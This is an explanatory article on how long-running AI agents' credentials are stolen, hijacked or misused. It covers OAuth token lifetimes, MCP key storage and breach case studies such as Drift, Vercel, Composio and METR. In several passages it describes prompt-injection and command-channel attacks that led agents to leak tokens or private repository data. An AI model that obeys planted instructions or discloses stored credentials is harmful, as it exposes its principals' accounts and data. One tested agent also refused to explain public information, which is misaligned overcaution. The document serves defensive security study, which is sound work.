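# Credential misuse and session hijacking in long-running AI agents

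## What does an AI agent hold after it has been enrolled?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools and online services. It may read mail, query a database or pay a bill, and each service it calls requires proof that the caller has a right of access. A credential supplies that proof. It may be an API key (a fixed string that a service issues to a program), a token, a browser cookie or a private cryptographic key. Credential misuse is the use of such access for a purpose its owner never approved. In session hijacking, an outsider takes control of a session, a series of requests that a service treats as coming from one party whose identity it has already checked. Both problems long predate language models, but agents make them harder because an agent can work unattended for months, and its credentials usually remain valid for at least as long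 as it does.

A company might set up an accounts agent in March to read the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, look up each supplier in a database, and pay invoices up to a set limit. The company is the agent's principal, the party for whom it acts. Enrolment, when an administrator registers the agent, checks it and gives it its first credentials, takes perhaps an afternoon. In September the agent is still running, and it has renewed and stored a good deal of access that nobody has looked at again.

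### One approval, thousands of renewals

OAuth 2.0 gives each program its own credential, so the owner doesn't have to share a password. Programs once used people's passwords to get into their accounts, and the company could have given the agent the mailbox password in the same way. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, edited by Hardt (2012), describes the problems with this practice. The program has to store the password, it gains access to everything the password opens, and the owner can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program too.

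In OAuth's terms, the finance manager, who has authority over the mailbox, is the resource owner, and the agent is the client. The mail provider runs an authorization server, which issues tokens, and a resource server, which holds the mail. In March the agent sends the manager to the provider's sign-in page. The manager signs in, probably with a code from a phone as well as a password, and approves a list of permissions, such as reading mail but not deleting it. The authorization server returns a short-lived code, which the agent exchanges for an access token, a string that represents a particular set of permissions for a particular period. The agent attaches this token to every request, and the resource server checks it and returns the mail.

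The agent never handles the password. In its usual form, though, the access token is a bearer token, which means that it works for whoever presents it. (Tokens tied to a key on the agent's own machine also exist.)

Access tokens expire quickly, often within about an hour. The authorization server can issue a refresh token alongside the access token so that the finance manager doesn't have to sign in every hour. The agent sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the mailbox. When the resource server rejects an expired access token, the agent presents the refresh token and receives a new access token, and sometimes a new refresh token, without any human involvement. An agent that renews its access token hourly from March to September does so more than 4,000 times after a single approval.

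How long this can continue depends on the provider. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft from the IETF, which maintains the OAuth 2.0 standard, points out that the standard has no binding rule about when such an approval should expire. Microsoft gives refresh tokens a default life of 90 days in most cases, but it issues a new token at every use without revoking the old one, so several working refresh tokens may exist for a single approval. *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (Simons, 2017) explains that under Microsoft's defaults at the time, a token could sit idle for at most 90 days, a limit a busy agent would never reach, and its maximum age was "until-revoked". Google's rule, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, is likewise based on inactivity, with a limit of six months, although a password change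 also ends a token that covers Gmail.

Some providers have begun to set a firm end date for credentials. Spotify's *Introducing refresh token expiration* (2026) announced that refresh tokens would expire after six months, after which the user has to sign in again. Under that rule, the accounts agent would have to go back to the finance manager in September. But Netskope's *AI Agents and the OAuth Trust Problem at Scale* (2026) found that the major enterprise platforms still let credentials persist by default until somebody revokes them. Netskope, a security vendor, also stresses that the multi-factor check, the code on the phone, happens only once, at consent. It estimates that an agent holds around ten such approvals and assumes five agents per employee, which would give a firm with 1,000 employees 50,000 live tokens. Even a tenth of that total would be more than most firms could review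 by hand.

### Keys in files and cookies in browsers

The payment service in the example also uses OAuth. The supplier database does not, and the agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic released MCP in late 2024 as an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that sits in front of a service and offers its functions to the agent as tools, such as "find supplier" or "list open orders". Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits.

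Authorization is optional under the Model Context Protocol. Servers that the agent reaches over the web should use OAuth 2.1, a stricter revision of OAuth 2.0. Servers that run on the agent's own machine should instead take their credentials "from the environment", meaning from settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

Those settings usually come from a file. In *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits explains that many services offer no OAuth, so the user creates an API key and pastes it into a configuration file. The application that hosts the agent then passes the key to the MCP server at start-up. Trail of Bits found this pattern even in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. The accounts agent's key to the supplier database therefore sits in a text file on a company server. Such keys are issued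 without a consent screen and in many cases have no expiry date, and the key the administrator pasted into the file in March is still there in September.

API keys also move between systems. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* describes how administrators connect outside tools to Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams. For three in four plugins, they can create a long-lived key, typically under a user or service account, and upload it to Microsoft. Copilot then sends the key with every request to that tool. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) observes that agents on developers' machines often inherit credentials already stored there, such as access tokens for code repositories, cloud logins, and keys for publishing software.

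The last kind of credential the agent holds is the session cookie. Suppose a few suppliers post their invoices only on a website. When the agent logs in through a browser, the site sets a cookie, a string that the browser returns with each later request so that the site can treat them all as one session. A cookie is normally a bearer credential too. Because the site issues it after login, a copy in another browser may work without repeating any second check that the login included, until the site ends the session.

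### What the March checks covered

A careful administrator who enrols an agent records who owns it, which model it runs on, its standing instructions, and which tools it may call and with what permissions. The infrastructure can add its own checks. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how SPIRE, a system that issues identities to running software, verifies properties of a process before issuing it an identity, such as the user account it runs under and the fingerprint of the software image it started from. Such checks are a form of attestation, which is signed evidence of what code or hardware is running.

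All of these facts were true in March. By September, the model's developer may have replaced the version, a colleague may have edited the instructions or added a tool, and the finance manager who gave consent may have changed jobs. Most such changes are innocent. The tokens stay valid through all of them, and Otsuka and colleagues note that the services that accept the tokens typically have no direct channel back to the server that issued them.

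Checking more often would help with changes like these, but it would help less with enrolment's other weakness, which is that checking what an agent is does not establish what it will do. The same model behaves differently depending on its instructions and what it has read. An agent that passes a flawless inspection at nine in the morning could still misbehave after opening a malicious invoice at ten.

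Much of this difficulty is easy to miss in a human login session. A person signs in, works for some hours and signs out, so the initial check stays recent throughout, and the person is there to authenticate again if the service asks. Otsuka and colleagues contrast this with agent tasks, which can run for hours or days and pass through several services and organisations without fresh authentication. The accounts agent may read an invoice on Friday, query the supplier database about a missing order number on Saturday, and pay on Monday. The mail provider, the database and the payment service each hold a record of only their own part of that task.

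Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that running agents on stored approvals is less new than it looks, since companies have run background jobs this way for many years and OAuth has long had the tools for it. That is true of the credentials, but the program that holds them is different. A nightly payment job runs fixed code, so anyone who has read the code knows roughly what the job will do with its access. An agent chooses its next step partly based on what it has just read, including some text written by strangers.

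An agent can also keep its access after the need for it has ended. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, counts credentials as part of that lasting state and warns that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. Research by Token Security, cited in a Help Net Security interview with its chief executive, *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had not been used since their creation but still had live credentials. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, found that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security also commissioned that survey and sells a remedy, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

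### How organisations equip their agents

The MCP figures that other papers repeat most often come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix. It reports that 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static keys (API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived and rarely changed), and 8.5% use OAuth. Ganesan cites these as findings about 5,205 open-source servers, which is slightly off because 5,205 is the number of code repositories Skverer collected. Skverer had a language model read each repository's README file, the introductory page. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to be real servers, which leaves roughly 3,600.

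The method has other weaknesses. The language model read only descriptions, not code. Skverer suspects that it judged poorly whether a server needs a credential at all, and the 88% figure depends on that judgment. The model also could not name the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. Static keys, OAuth and these unknowns add up to almost exactly 88%, so the model identified a credential type for only about 62% of servers. Among those, static keys outnumber OAuth by about six to one, which is a more reliable result than the 88%. It dates from October 2025, and OAuth's share may well have grown since.

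In a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a company that sells API management software, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, according to Otsuka and colleagues. Shared keys make later investigation harder because the log records every program that uses the same key under one name.

Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) covers a different survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran for the vendor Aembit. In that survey, 43% of organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% said that agents sometimes operate under a human user's identity. More than half reported using identities of the kind that SPIRE issues, so many firms evidently combine several of these practices. Some 68% could not very clearly distinguish their agents' actions from those of their staff. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey,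 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords.

Vendors paid for much of this work, and the surveys asked different questions, so their results agree less closely than the similar numbers suggest. Still, in each survey the figure for shared or static credentials is above 40%, and contrary evidence is hard to find. Some of those credentials are already public. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

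### Three kinds of compromise

An attacker who wants the accounts agent's access can copy a credential, take over an open connection, or steer the agent itself. A "compromised agent" is an agent in any of these situations.

| | Who acts | From where | With whose key |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credential theft** | An outsider | Usually the outsider's own machine | A copy of the agent's key |
| **Session hijacking** | An outsider | Inside a session or command channel that is already authenticated | The agent's key opened the session; the outsider may never hold it |
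| **Hijacked agent** | The agent | Its usual machine | The agent's own key |

In the example, credential theft might mean that somebody reads the configuration file, copies the supplier database key and queries the database from another country. Session hijacking might mean that somebody takes control of the channel the company uses to instruct the agent, and orders a payment. The two sometimes overlap, since an outsider who copies a session cookie and uses it has both stolen a credential and taken over a live session.

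A hijacked agent keeps its credentials but uses them for the attacker's purposes. Attackers usually hijack an agent through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in text that the agent reads and the agent follows them. This is possible because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no dependable way to separate them. For example, an invoice might include a line in tiny print saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should update the account number before paying. The agent may comply because it processes that line like the rest of the document. Coding agents face the same risk from bug reports and documentation for third-party software.

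Netskope describes the result as a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program with genuine authority that somebody else tricks it into using. The payment request comes from the right machine, with a valid token and within the permissions that the finance manager approved, so it passes the credential checks. Any sign of trouble would have to be in the action itself or in what led up to it. A hijacking can also become credential theft if planted text instructs the agent to send out its own API key.

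Any detector will miss some of these attacks and flag some legitimate sessions, and four measures describe how often. Suppose a service handles 1,000 agent sessions, of which 20 are under attack. The base rate, the share of all sessions that are attacked, is 2%. A detector flags 18 of the 20, so its recall, the share of real attacks that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 49 of the 980 legitimate sessions, a false positive rate of 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are real attacks, is 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

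## How are an agent's credentials stolen and used elsewhere?

Suppose somebody copies the accounts agent's mail token and presents it to the mail provider from a laptop in another country. The provider's resource server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers reading mail. The token passes all three checks, so the server returns the mail. In this attack, called a replay, the thief reuses a real credential somewhere its owner never used it, without guessing a password or forging anything.

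Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop a replay, because the provider asked for the code from the phone only once, in March. Requiring a new code with every request would stop the thief but would lock out the real agent too, since it has no phone.

A thief who copies only an access token can replay it for about an hour, while a refresh token or an API key may work for months. Some services accept a refresh token only together with a secret that identifies the client program, but that secret is often stored on the same server. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis of one of the cases below, points out that OAuth tokens also remain valid after a password change, so changing the password, the usual first response to a suspected break-in, may not lock the thief out. Google makes an exception for Gmail tokens, which stop working when the password changes.

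A thief's main uncertainty is whether a copied credential still works. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who advertise stolen session tokens together with "checkers", programs that test whether the tokens are still valid.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other business software, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records and support cases. Each customer approves the connection once, and Drift stores the resulting OAuth tokens. By the summer of 2025, it held tokens for hundreds of companies.

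The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, traced the theft to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. An intruder had access to the account from March to June. They downloaded code, added a guest user and studied both companies' systems, then entered Drift's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took the customers' tokens. When CyberScoop reported these findings, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

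The thief used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). SC Media reports that more than 700 Salesforce customers were affected. The thief exported large volumes of data from many of them and searched it for more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues judge that the thief's main aim was to collect these credentials. On 9 August, the thief also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

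Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company among the victims, published a timeline of the theft. On the evening of 12 August, the thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the Drift credential and, one second later, requested a list of every type of record there. Over the next two days, the thief looked up how Salesforce structures support cases, counted accounts, contacts and users, and checked how many requests the system would allow. Cloudflare thinks the thief checked this limit to stay below the level that would attract attention.

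Nearly 48 hours later, on 16 August, the thief came back, counted the support cases and stopped. The next morning, the thief used a new network address to steal the text of the cases in a bulk export that took just over three minutes. The thief deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished, but Cloudflare's staff later reconstructed the job from other logs.

Salesloft and Salesforce ended the campaign on 20 August by revoking every active token of the Drift application. The thief had ended its attack on Cloudflare three days earlier. Cloudflare learned of the theft from the two companies on 23 August. It then searched the stolen support-ticket text for anything customers had pasted in, and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

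### Context.ai and Vercel

In 2026, an attacker reached Vercel, a platform where developers host websites and applications, through a small AI company called Context.ai. Vercel was never a Context.ai customer, whereas Cloudflare had chosen to use Drift.

In June 2025, Context.ai launched a consumer product whose AI agents made presentations and documents and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted. Context.ai then held a token for an account in Vercel's Google Workspace, which includes the company's mail, documents and calendars.

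In February 2026, malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer, reportedly after the employee downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. Lumma is an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, cookies and tokens and sends them to the malware's operator. The attacker used the stolen data to enter Context.ai's AWS environment in March and copied the OAuth tokens of Context.ai's users. Trend Micro first dated the start of the break-in to June 2024 but later corrected this to about February 2026, which reduced its estimate of the attacker's time inside from 22 months to about two.

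Context.ai noticed the intrusion that same month. It hired the forensics firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut down the entire AWS environment. It learned only in April, after Vercel supplied information, that the attacker had probably taken tokens too. Shutting down the servers could not have cancelled those tokens, because Google decides whether to accept a token for Google Workspace. Google had no reason to refuse this one until somebody revoked it.

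The attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached internal systems and read customers' environment variables, where developers store API keys and database passwords (Vercel, 2026). Marking a variable as sensitive seems to have protected it, but Trend Micro notes that this option was off by default, so developers who never noticed it had weaker protection for all their secrets.

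Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and advised the affected customers to replace their credentials at once. Over the next few days, it searched its logs more widely and found a small number of further victims. It did not close the incident until 16 October. According to Trend Micro, the attacker was using the token from March, but neither company has given the day it stopped working.

### Composio

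Composio's main business is connecting developers' AI agents to GitHub, Gmail, Slack and other services and storing the tokens for those connections.

Composio (2026) reports that an attacker used a language model to generate many combinations of exploits and tried them until one gave a foothold in an internal AI agent, which the company used to monitor its infrastructure and report failing connections. From there the attacker reached the automated systems that repair those connections, and eventually could run code in the environment where customers' agents use their tools. About 0.3% of active connections leaked, including 5,001 to GitHub accounts. The attacker could probably also reach a cache holding 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to call Composio.

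This thief had far less time than the others. Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. on 21 May, and it disclosed the breach the same day. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that late that night Composio indicated to Hyperagent, one of its customers, that the theft included GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent's own customers.

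Some of the stolen tokens opened the Gmail accounts of Composio employees. The attacker used this access against secondary systems that log people in by emailing them a link, which anyone who can read the mailbox can follow. Vercel's attacker may have moved from a Workspace account to a Vercel account in a similar way, but that is a guess, and Vercel had not disclosed the technique when Trend Micro wrote in April.

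Composio ended the access by revoking far more credentials than it knew the attacker had taken. It revoked all its users' GitHub tokens and deleted every API key created before the night of 22 May, which broke the applications of customers who had not yet replaced their keys. It could not revoke some connections, and for most API keys at other services the end users had to act themselves. Composio also warned that deleting a connection on its platform does not necessarily cancel the token at the service that issued it. The same problem had arisen in Context.ai's shutdown two months earlier.

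Companies that store their customers' credentials are attractive targets because one break-in gives access to many other companies. After a breach at Braintrust, which stores its customers' keys for AI models, Jaime Blasco of the security firm Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool becomes a "credential warehouse".

### Harvesting from developers' machines

Thieves can also steal credentials directly from software developers' machines. Developers build programs largely from packages, ready-made components downloaded from public registries such as npm, and installing a package can run its author's code. In the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, attackers published malicious versions of the packages of Nx, a popular build tool. Ganesan reports that they collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines and ran AI command-line tools already installed there to search for secrets.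 Mandiant investigated a credential stealer named QUIETVAULT that also used a victim's local AI tool. Attackers can evidently use an AI assistant's permission to read a developer's files to search them for credentials.

The Shai-Hulud worm could spread on its own. It stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to publish infected versions of the packages its victims maintained, which then infected developers who installed them. Ganesan attributes the spread to long-lived publishing tokens that the registry accepted from any machine.

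The security company GitGuardian analysed data from the worm's second wave and identified 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines. Each live secret appeared in eight places on average, such as configuration files, command histories and cached tokens, according to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). A developer who deletes a key from the obvious file may leave several copies behind. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) shows that 3,869 of the machines held ten or fewer secrets, while 405 held more than a hundred. Some 59% of the machines were build servers, which compile and test code automatically for a whole team, rather than personal computers.

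These figures count the secrets the worm could reach, not how many were later used or for how long. The Nx and Shai-Hulud cases are therefore better evidence of how easily credentials leak than of what happens afterwards. The Hacker News describes a later attack through LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models, that collected cloud credentials, API tokens and login keys in much the same way.

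### What an AI key is worth

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, disclosed on 31 August that a thief had taken one of its API keys in March. The case shows in detail what the thief did with the key.

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented server and controlled them through a web dashboard that an AI had largely written. The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login, but a bug silently disabled it, and for several days anybody on the internet could use the dashboard. METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard by searching newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then told one of the agents to reveal its API key, and the agent did. The attacker also left a way to get back into the server, but the API key was more valuable because it worked from anywhere.

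Over about three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume model credits worth roughly $600,000. METR says this raised no alarm because it regularly runs very large evaluations, so its staff were used to high usage and to odd error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. Its internal usage dashboard did not show all staff the requests that had hit those limits. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert anyone and no natural ceiling on spending. At the time, it was not possible to set a limit on that kind of key.

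The theft ended when METR realised that no evaluation had caused the increase. It traced the key to the researcher's server, replaced every credential there and later added spending alerts to its keys where it could. The key gave access only to publicly available models, and METR believes the attacker did not reach any sensitive data. In May, METR learned from a tip-off about a second group of attackers, who apparently wanted money and possibly access to the most advanced models.

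Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the market for AI credentials in September. Google saw more buyers and sellers on underground forums during 2026, and the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Buyers mostly want accounts for commercial models such as Claude and Gemini and for coding agents such as Cursor and Devin, according to a Japanese account of the findings, ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. They want stolen keys because powerful models are expensive to run and the victim pays for the use.

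The supply of exposed credentials has also grown, with GitGuardian counting 1,275,105 exposed secrets for AI services, 81% more than a year earlier. ITmedia reports that infostealers, including a version of Lumma, now search for AI tools' configuration files as well as browser data. The accounts agent's key to the supplier database is stored in such a file.

In one intrusion that Google describes, the attacker used a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed to get into the victim's Google Cloud environment. There the attacker turned on paid AI services, started large machines and, as IT Brief Australia also reports, requested a larger GPU quota. According to ITmedia, the attacker also created a new service account with editing rights and exported its key. After that, revoking the GitHub token alone would not have ended the attacker's access.

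Google's report also describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot and a team of agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected the credentials and fixed technical problems without human help. On a separate criminal server, Google's researchers found more than 23,800 secrets and a dashboard for sorting and testing them as they came in.

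### What was visible at the time

In all four cases where the course of events is known, the thief used a valid credential and kept access until someone revoked it.

| | **How long the thief had access** | **What was there to see** | **How the owner found out** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drift tokens** | Up to 12 days | New network addresses, unfamiliar client software, a bulk export | Salesloft and Salesforce told Cloudflare |
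| **Context.ai token** | From March 2026; end date unpublished | An outside application with very broad permissions; reads of many customers' secrets | Context.ai learned of the token theft from Vercel |
| **METR key** | About three weeks | A surge in model use | Staff could not match the surge to an evaluation |
| **Composio connections** | About eight hours of suspected GitHub abuse | Extensive probing; calls from new addresses | Composio detected the attacker and told its customers |

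The network address is the most obvious clue, since a copied credential is usually used from a different machine. Both addresses in Cloudflare's timeline also appear in Larsen and colleagues' list for the whole campaign. Salesforce, which could see all its customers' traffic, could in principle have noticed one machine presenting the Drift tokens of unrelated companies. Cloudflare had less evidence, and because the thief's first address belonged to AWS, where Drift also ran, even a careful reader of the logs might have mistaken the login for Drift's.

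Address checks also block legitimate users. After its breach, Composio restricted existing API keys to the addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before. This locked out some customers with valid keys because they were on a private network service or their address had changed. Address checks may also miss a thief who uses a legitimate address, as in the six-hour harvesting campaign in Google's report, which ran from inside a victim's cloud environment.

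In the Drift case, the name that client software gives for itself provided some evidence of the theft. One of the thief's programs identified itself to Salesforce as "Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests a tool for taking data from many organisations. On 9 August, three days before the break-in, the thief had also used TruffleHog, a well-known scanner for leaked secrets, to try an invalid Cloudflare API token, which Cloudflare's systems rejected. But other names on Larsen and colleagues' list belong to ordinary programming tools that thousands of legitimate programs use, and a caller can give any name.

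The thief's behaviour is harder to disguise. A website chat agent has little reason to count a company's user accounts, look up its request limits and then export every support case in three minutes. But someone can recognise this as odd only if they know what the agent normally does and are watching at the time. METR had the clearest signal, about $600,000 of unexplained use, but missed it for three weeks because its normal use was already so large and erratic.

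A Vercel customer reported that OpenAI sent an alert about a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed its breach. The customer said the key had never existed anywhere but on Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is one person's account and does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then. It still advises security teams to treat such alerts as urgent, because the company that issued a key may learn of its theft before the company that stored it.

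## How can an agent's credentials be misused without being stolen?

The thieves in the previous cases copied a credential and used it from somewhere else, so the receiving service could at least detect an unfamiliar address. An outsider can also exploit a credential without copying it, by entering a connection the agent has already opened, taking over the account that gives the agent its orders, or writing something the agent will read. Agents sometimes also misuse their access with no outsider involved. In most of these situations, the accounts agent's mail token would stay on the company's server, and the mail provider would receive requests from the same machine as in March.

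### Entering a session that is already open

The MCP server in front of the supplier database may serve several agents at once, so it gives each connection a session identifier to tell them apart. In an older web version of the protocol, the client holds a connection open, and the server replies with an address that contains the identifier. The client sends each request to that address, and the server returns the answers through the open connection. Anybody who learns the identifier can send requests to the same address.

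JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains how an outsider could learn a session's identifier in oatpp-mcp, software that adds MCP to the Oat++ web framework. The program used the memory address of each session's data as that session's identifier. When a session closed, the program freed the memory, and a later session often got the same address and therefore the same identifier. An attacker could open and close many sessions quickly, note their identifiers, and wait for the server to assign one of them to a legitimate client.

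From then on, the server would process the attacker's requests as if the client had sent them. It would send the answers to the client, so the attacker couldn't see them but could choose what the client received. Most clients accept only answers with an event number they expect, but many clients count up from a low number, so an attacker can send a batch of requests with low numbers until one matches.

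JFrog, a software security company, demonstrated the attack with a test server that recommends Python packages and a connected Claude client. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude showed the attacker's choice and dropped the answer to the user's request. An attacker could target the accounts agent by sending a look-up for a different supplier, and the agent might mistake that supplier's bank details for the ones it had requested.

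In such an attack, the MCP server receives a request with a valid session identifier. The request may come from a new address, but legitimate clients also open new connections during a session, so a second connection is weak evidence of an attack. The attack is even harder to detect from the supplier database behind the server, because the MCP server queries it from the usual machine with the usual stored key.

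This flaw seems moderately dangerous in practice. It affects only servers that use the older web connection, and the attacker must be able to reach the server over the network. JFrog's formal advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), scores it 6.8 out of 10. On the day of disclosure, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no exploitation and judged the attack hard to automate, but rated its potential technical impact as total, according to the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025).

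Random identifiers would have prevented the attack, and the newer web version of MCP already requires them. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* recommends a stronger check: on every request, the server should confirm that the caller's token belongs to whoever opened the session. An outsider who knew the identifier but had no such token could not use the session. Bright Security also advises ending the session when the token expires or is revoked.

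Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) found similar problems when they tested CORAL, a system that agents use to exchange messages and payments. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, they thought its design was robust, including its session isolation, but found authentication and authorization failures at the gateway in its public implementation.

### Taking over the account that gives the orders

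An attacker who can give an agent orders does not need to guess session identifiers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, takes orders through messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Depending on its settings, it can read and write files, search the web and run commands on its owner's computer. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, investigated OpenClaw and concluded that the most dangerous attacks on such platforms may exploit trust, configuration and autonomy, not just low-level bugs.

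*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes a simulated takeover that Okta ran on an OpenClaw agent powered by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Okta assumed that the owner regularly used Telegram to control the agent and had given it full access to a computer, including Apple's Keychain, which stores passwords and tokens. Okta also assumed that an attacker already had access to the owner's Telegram account.

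The testers, playing the attacker, asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be a security risk. The agent praised this caution and displayed a refresh token in a window on the computer's screen, which the attacker could not see. The testers then reset the agent, which erased its memory of the window's contents. They asked for a screenshot of the desktop, and the agent posted one in the Telegram chat with the token visible.

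Neither request looks especially dangerous alone. The agent had reason to be careful with the screenshot only if it remembered what it had just displayed, and whoever controls the channel can make it forget. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* quotes Kirk's advice that anyone trying to trick an agent has to work "long and slow". An attacker who has taken over someone's Telegram account may have plenty of time to do that before the owner notices.

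The mail provider that issued the token would have seen nothing unusual up to that point, because the agent read a stored token on its own machine and may not have sent the provider any request. Any sign of the takeover would be in Telegram's login records or in the chat itself. Once the attacker replayed the token from another computer, the case would become ordinary credential theft.

Kirk and Daly describe single trials and give no success rates, so the tests show what can happen, not how often. In another trial, an agent supplied the refresh token for a test Gmail account when asked, then warned that the token was now exposed and that the owner should revoke it. But agents built on Claude models often recognised suspicious requests, especially after repeated attempts, and stayed wary for the rest of the conversation. One acknowledged having live credentials in its context and refused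 to write code that would expose them. Another was so suspicious that it would not explain how the computer stored a session token until the testers pointed out that this was public information.

The tests date from April 2026, and newer models may refuse these particular requests. Better refusals would not fully solve the problem, because an agent's owner has legitimate reasons to ask for a screenshot, a stored token or a reset. METR's attacker also gained control of the unprotected web dashboard used to send commands, and told an agent to reveal its key.

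### The agent as a confused deputy

An outsider who can't reach the command channel may still be able to place text where the agent will read it. This problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. The program at fault was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run.

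A compiler had permission to write in the directory where it was installed so that it could record statistics on which language features people used. The system's billing file was in the same directory, and ordinary users could not write to it. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging notes, and when a user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, which it could. The compiler had one kind of authority from the system and another from the user, and it used the system's authority to carry out the user's request.

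Hardy concluded that computers needed capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the debugging file. A user with no right to change the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give.

This repair is harder to make in an agent. The compiler received the file name in a known place, so a programmer could see which part of its input came from the user. When an agent makes a request, nothing in the request shows whether the agent was acting on its principal's instructions or on a stranger's document.

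Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected the account to Claude Desktop, which was running Claude 4 Opus. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing planted instructions. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look through the open issues.

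The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. The information included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each action, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

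GitHub received a valid token from the owner's usual software. The agent used it to list issues, read repositories and open a pull request, all within the token's permissions. The only problem was that the agent moved private material into a public place. Invariant Labs stresses that the MCP server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch. Ganesan traces the leak to a single token that covered every repository the user could access.

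Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak whatever the issue contained, because the agent had to read one repository and write to another. It would also block legitimate tasks that need two repositories, such as copying a fix from one project to another. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but an owner could get much the same protection by issuing a token that works for only one repository.

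A year later, "Comment and Control" showed that the problem affected more than one product. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Aonan Guan and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University hijacked three coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The agents ran in GitHub Actions, a service that starts tasks automatically when something changes in a repository. The researchers planted text where outsiders normally write, such as in pull request titles and issue comments.

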